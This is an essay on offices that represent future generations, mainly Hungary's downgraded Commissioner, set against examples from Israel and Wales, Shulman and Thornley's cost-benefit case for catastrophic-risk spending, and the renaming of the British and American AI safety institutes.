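An ombudsman who keeps an AI regulator honest could do so for the sake of people already alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that their interests alone justify far more spending on catastrophic risk than governments now approve. The two authors start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war. Treating the risks as independent, they get a combined risk of

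1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent.

If the risk of a global catastrophe is constant, it is about 1.85 percent per decade. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of fewer than 9 billion. An average American's risk of dying in one within ten years is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then estimate that a package of American measures, such as vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies put a money value on small reductions in people's risk of death. At the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, $7 million per life, the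 benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar and think 0.5 is closer to the truth, but neither figure is based on a measurement. Counting only Americans alive today, the package's costs exceed its benefits if the reduction is below about 0.08 points. The calculation also provides little evidence about AI in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics.

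Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of the calculation for a democratic reason. If preventing future people from existing would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice now could be worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Voters would not accept the taxes or the cuts to pensions and health care that this might require. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade people instead of asking governments to go beyond what citizens will pay for. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, enough for extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start to rebuild.

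Longtermists can answer that cost-benefit analysis rarely inspires voters and politicians, and that people who aren't longtermists may also find it especially terrible for one generation to end humanity. A survey that Shulman and Thornley cite supports them. Only 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but the share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. A public advocate for future generations could make that case year after year.

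Shulman and Thornley also concede that their argument won't produce action by itself. Everyone gains from a safer world, but each person who works for one bears a large share of the burden and gets a small share of the benefit, and politicians have little incentive to take up the cause. That is a good reason to pay somebody to do it, but it doesn't yet show that this person should represent the unborn, because an advocate for the living would ask for most of the same measures.

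The two advocates would disagree most about how fast to develop AI. As Shulman and Thornley note, very cautious regulation could deprive living people of new cures and other life-extending technologies. A seventy-year-old might reasonably accept a small risk of catastrophe for a chance to get those cures in time. People born in 2150 would probably have the cures either way, but they would never exist if humanity went extinct first. An advocate for future generations would therefore ask for delay in some cases where an analysis of living people's interests favours going ahead. Voters would have the most to lose from the delay, so a government would find this advice especially hard to accept.

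## What the downgrade shows about whether such offices last

Many people read the 2012 downgrade as a government weakening an adviser because it disliked the adviser's warnings. Others point out that the new majority was rebuilding the whole Hungarian state. On their reading, the Commissioner was one of many officials who lost a post, and we can learn little from the case about offices for future generations. A more hopeful sign is that the deputy kept a title and a place in the constitution, perhaps because enough people had come to value the office.

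### Was the Commissioner too much trouble?

The powers Parliament removed are the best evidence that the office had annoyed people in power. If Parliament had merged the offices only to save money, it could have given all of the office's powers to the chief ombudsman. Instead, it kept the ombudsman's right to comment on bills, which a government can ignore, and dropped several powers that relied on the courts.

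The office's record fits this reading less well. Fülöp rarely used his stronger powers in his first years. The parties that weakened the office had also sponsored its creation, and it is hard to point to a dispute that changed their minds.

Israel is a clearer example. Its parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a former judge. He could demand information from ministries and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, a delay that could kill the bill if it came at the wrong moment. Members complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, they appointed no successor, and they later repealed the law that created the commission. Israel was not merging its watchdogs at the time, so the commission's own unpopularity is the most likely explanation.

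### Or did the whole system change?

In Hungary, officials who had nothing to do with the environment lost their posts too. András Jóri, the former data protection commissioner, recalls in *Az adatvédelmi biztos végnapjai* (2026) that the institution and his career as an ombudsman both ended on the last day of 2011. Orbán also ousted András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court, that year.

The new majority had started with the Constitutional Court. Until 2010 each party in Parliament had one seat on the committee that nominated the judges, so government and opposition usually had to agree on a candidate. Fidesz and its ally then gave themselves seats in proportion to their size. By 2026 they had chosen eleven of the fifteen judges without any other party's support, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group.

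The most useful comparison is with the commissioner for minorities, whose post Parliament turned into a deputy's job in the same law. That commissioner had a different subject and different opponents, and the old constitution mentioned the post by name. The general overhaul therefore explains the timing of the downgrade and the form of the new post, but not why nobody received several of Fülöp's powers.

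Even if this reading is correct, it should not be reassuring, because an office that represents people who will be alive in 2100 has to survive more than one overhaul of the state.

### What the deputies achieved

The hopeful reading depends on whether the surviving post was worth having. In *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, Krajnyák (2023) concludes that the post influences environmental protection in Hungary. The court rulings on national parks in 2015 and forests in 2020 support her conclusion. In June 2025 the deputy contributed to a bigger ruling, decision 5/2025 on the climate law.

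The 2020 law required Hungary to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from the 1990 level by 2030. Fifty MPs challenged it. By the government's own account, Hungary had already reached the target by 2023, so the law required no further cuts for the rest of the decade. The Constitutional Court held that this divided the burden unfairly between present and future generations.

The judges could not decide the case on the court's 1994 rule against lowering environmental protection, because Parliament had never set a higher target. They relied instead on the principles of precaution and prevention, which oblige Parliament to keep reviewing its laws as scientific knowledge changes. A law can therefore become unconstitutional if Parliament does not update it. In *Recent development/climate litigation*, Gyula Bándi, the present deputy, calls this a "new and promising" development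 of the 1994 rule.

Bándi was only one of several experts the court consulted in 2025. It also asked the Academy of Sciences and all ten national park directorates for their opinions, according to the Constitutional Court's *A döntés háttere*. The constitution's article on natural resources does not mention the climate, but Bándi argued that it covers the climate. The judges referred to his opinion when they reached the same conclusion, according to his office's *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye*. They also built on the deputies' earlier work by extending a principle from the forest ruling, which a deputy had helped to bring about, to all natural resources.

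The ruling has had less effect outside the courtroom. The court annulled the 40 percent target from 30 June 2026 and told Parliament to pass a comprehensive climate law by the same day. Parliament missed the deadline, so the target lapsed with no replacement. In July the environment minister, László Gajdos, said that a new act could be ready by November (Népszava, *Gajdos László*, 2026). In October campaigners were asking him for at least four weeks to comment on the ministry's draft. Such delays are common in Hungary. Domány (2026), in *Van olyan alkotmánybírósági döntés, amelyet 2013 óta nem hajtott végre a parlament*, counted fourteen rulings that Parliament had not carried out, one of them since 2013.

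### When the chief ombudsman does not act

In 2025 Parliament turned several emergency decrees on mining, forestry and nature conservation into permanent law. Bándi objected that the new forestry rules allowed more clear-felling, which he thought incompatible with decision 5/2025. He twice asked the chief ombudsman to take such legislation to the Constitutional Court, but by the spring of 2026 neither request had succeeded.

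Fülöp could have sent the petition himself. Losing that power is the clearest harm from the downgrade. Debisso and Szabó report that the chief had never rejected an investigation the deputy initiated, but agreeing to investigate a problem is easier for a chief ombudsman than challenging the government's legislation in court.

The deputy's right to warn the public may also be less secure than it looks. In November 2025, Hungarian lawyers and commentators were arguing about statements by the deputy for minorities that had disappeared from the ombudsman's website. One statement warned about a law that lets municipalities protect their "local identity", and about the local rules that followed. Népszava's *Az alapvető jogok biztosa tavaly még eltávolította a kirekesztésre figyelmeztető dokumentumokat* (2026) attributes the removal to the chief ombudsman, Imre Juhász. In June 2026, after the government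 had changed, Juhász published his own report on essentially the same problem. Bándi also works under Juhász, although the missing statements did not concern future generations.

Both foreign and Hungarian observers have questioned the chief ombudsman's independence. In 2022 the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, which grades these institutions for the UN system, lowered Hungary's grade from "A" to "B". Its reviewers thought the office had done too little for groups such as refugees, ethnic minorities and LGBT people. They did not assess the deputy's environmental work, but the deputy needs the chief's signature for almost anything that might trouble a government.

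The Hungarian Helsinki Committee made a similar criticism in 2026. Only the government, a quarter of MPs, the head of the supreme court, the chief prosecutor and the chief ombudsman could ask the Constitutional Court to review a law without a complaint from someone it had harmed. The committee wrote that none of the three officials had acted as a counterweight to the previous government, and that such reviews had become very rare. It wants civic groups to have the same right.

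The deputy's survival preserved some influence, but when Hungary most needed an independent watchdog, someone else had the power to decide. The deputy can persuade judges who ask for an opinion and can bring campaigners together, as Bándi did in September 2025 when his office helped organise a conference on the new climate law, *Milyen legyen Magyarország új Klímatörvénye?* (2025).

### Wales and the case for involving the public

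Wales spread responsibility more widely. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires more than forty public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises these bodies and can review what they do. They must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to deal with the problem.

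The first Welsh commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed the government's planned motorway around Newport. Ministers dropped the project in 2019, mainly because of its cost and environmental damage. Her office continued, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. An office can therefore oppose an expensive project without losing its powers. However, Howe could only advise, which probably made her easier to tolerate than Shoham.

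If the Welsh parliament abolished the commissioner, the duties on public bodies would stay in force until it repealed them too. But an ordinary majority could do both in one bill, and ministers already choose the commissioner and set the office's budget. Labour led every Welsh government in the Act's first ten years, so those years did not show how the office would fare under a party that disliked it. The duties are also hard to enforce. When campaigners used the Act to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge found its duties too vague and aspirational to help them.

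The political scientist Graham Smith thinks that offices for future generations should rely less on their own expertise and more on the public. An official who speaks for the unborn on personal authority is open to the objection that they lack a democratic mandate, and politicians lose little by removing someone few voters have heard of. Smith wants the office to involve citizens regularly, above all through assemblies whose members are chosen by lot and have time to hear and debate evidence. The office could then defend positions that ordinary people had reached after careful thought, and a government that abolished it would also be rejecting those people's work.

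Wales did some of this before it passed the Act, through a national conversation called The Wales We Want. Hungary offers a rough test of Smith's idea, because Fülöp credited outside support with saving the deputy's post. But that support came largely from organised groups with their own members. The members of a citizens' assembly go home after a few weekends and might not come back to defend the office years later. Smith's proposal would probably do more for an office's legitimacy than for its survival, unless the assemblies met often enough to become well known.

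### Hungary after the 2026 election

Orbán lost power on 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party (Junge Welt, *Ungarns Premier kündigt neue Verfassung an*, 2026). Tisza has a two-thirds majority, so it could restore the independent Commissioner without any other party's votes.

Parliament declared in the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law (2026), dated 13 July, that it would write a new constitution after wide consultation. The parts that took effect that month ended the President's term early and restored a retirement age of seventy for constitutional judges, but left the ombudsman and the deputies as they were. In August Parliament elected Baka, the judge whom Orbán had ousted in 2011, as President (Hallam, 2026, *Hungary's parliament elects Orban critic as new president*). Baka now has the right to nominate the chief ombudsman when the post falls vacant.

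The most detailed call to strengthen the future-generations post is *Fenntartható Magyarország* (2026), by a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. It recommends an ombudsman with powers of his own, either in a separate office or inside the present one. He would take a more active part in checking laws and large investments, join official proceedings (mainly at the appeal stage), and have a more secure budget and his own research staff. Bándi sat on the committee, so it was partly asking for more powers for his own post, but his failed requests to the chief are still a good argument for those powers.

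The same committee wanted a separate environment ministry and a unified environmental authority. The new government has created the ministry, and Simon (2026) reports in *Tíz év után újra lesz önálló környezetvédelmi hatóság Magyarországon* that an independent authority will return after a ten-year absence. There has been no sign of a government bill to restore the Commissioner. Juhász remains the chief ombudsman and Bándi the deputy.

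Campaigners have also had other priorities. Nearly 200 groups sent the government their own draft of a climate law in July. Attila Szabó, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, asked for faster courts, wider rights for civic groups to sue and an independent legal aid service in a list of demands for environmental decision-making (*Átlátható döntések, részvételiség, társadalmi egyeztetés*, 2026). He did not mention the ombudsman. Groups that can sue need a guardian less, but the omission also suggests that the old office no longer has a strong following.

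### Which safeguards could have worked?

In 1995 Hungary's Parliament tried to make the constitution hard to replace by requiring four fifths of MPs to agree on the procedure for drafting a new one. The two-thirds majority of 2010 repealed that rule. The Constitutional Court offers little help in such cases. In August 2026 it acknowledged that it has no real control over the content of the Fundamental Law, according to Sereg (2026), in *Az Alkotmánybíróság utolsó döntése felért egy beismeréssel*.

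The table applies this to six common safeguards.

| Safeguard | Did the Commissioner have it? | Could it have stopped a two-thirds majority in 2011? | When it can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional status | Not by name | No. The minorities commissioner had it and became a deputy anyway | When the government is short of two thirds |
| Election by a supermajority | Yes | No. One political alliance had enough votes to choose alone | When parties have to agree on a candidate |
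| Protected budget | Partly, as a chapter of the state budget | No. The new law abolished the office that the money was for | When a government tries to starve an office of funds |
| Own right to go to court | Yes | No. The court could not review the content of a new constitution | Against ordinary laws, such as the forestry rules of 2025 |
| Public constituency | Partly, mostly NGOs | Not entirely, but by Fülöp's account it saved the deputy's post | When a government cares about its reputation |
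| Duties on other bodies | No | No, though Parliament would have had more to repeal | When a government removes the official but leaves the duties |

Only public support seems to have made a difference in 2011, though the evidence is mainly Fülöp's own account. Pressure from abroad did not save Jóri's data protection office either. EU law requires such authorities to be independent, but the EU court ruled more than two years too late. An ombudsman for future generations has even less protection under EU law, which does not require countries to have one.

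Several of these safeguards would work against most governments, which have much smaller majorities. Israel's commission had almost none of them, and the Knesset needed only an ordinary majority to end it. Requiring a two-thirds vote to elect an office's head can even do harm when one party holds that many seats, because the party can present its own choice as a national consensus. Tisza now has a two-thirds majority. In August 2026 Parliament elected the head of a new office for recovering public money to a six-year term, after most Fidesz and KDNP members had left the room (Telex's *Hungarian Parliament appoints political scientist Anna Unger to head office* (2026)).

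### The AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States gave their AI safety institutes far less protection than Hungary gave its Commissioner. Both governments founded their institutes in 2023 to test advanced models, and neither passed a law to do so. The British institute is part of the technology ministry, and the American one is part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department.

In February 2025 British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. That June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to serve as industry's main contact in government. Both kept testing models. The American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, and the British institute published a report on trends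 in frontier AI that December.

As in Hungary, the institutes survived with new names and different tasks. But Orbán needed two thirds of Parliament to change the Commissioner's job, while the British and American governments needed only to announce the change. A law that defined an institute's task and guaranteed its access to models would force an ordinary government to win a vote before changing that task, though it would not stop a majority like Orbán's.
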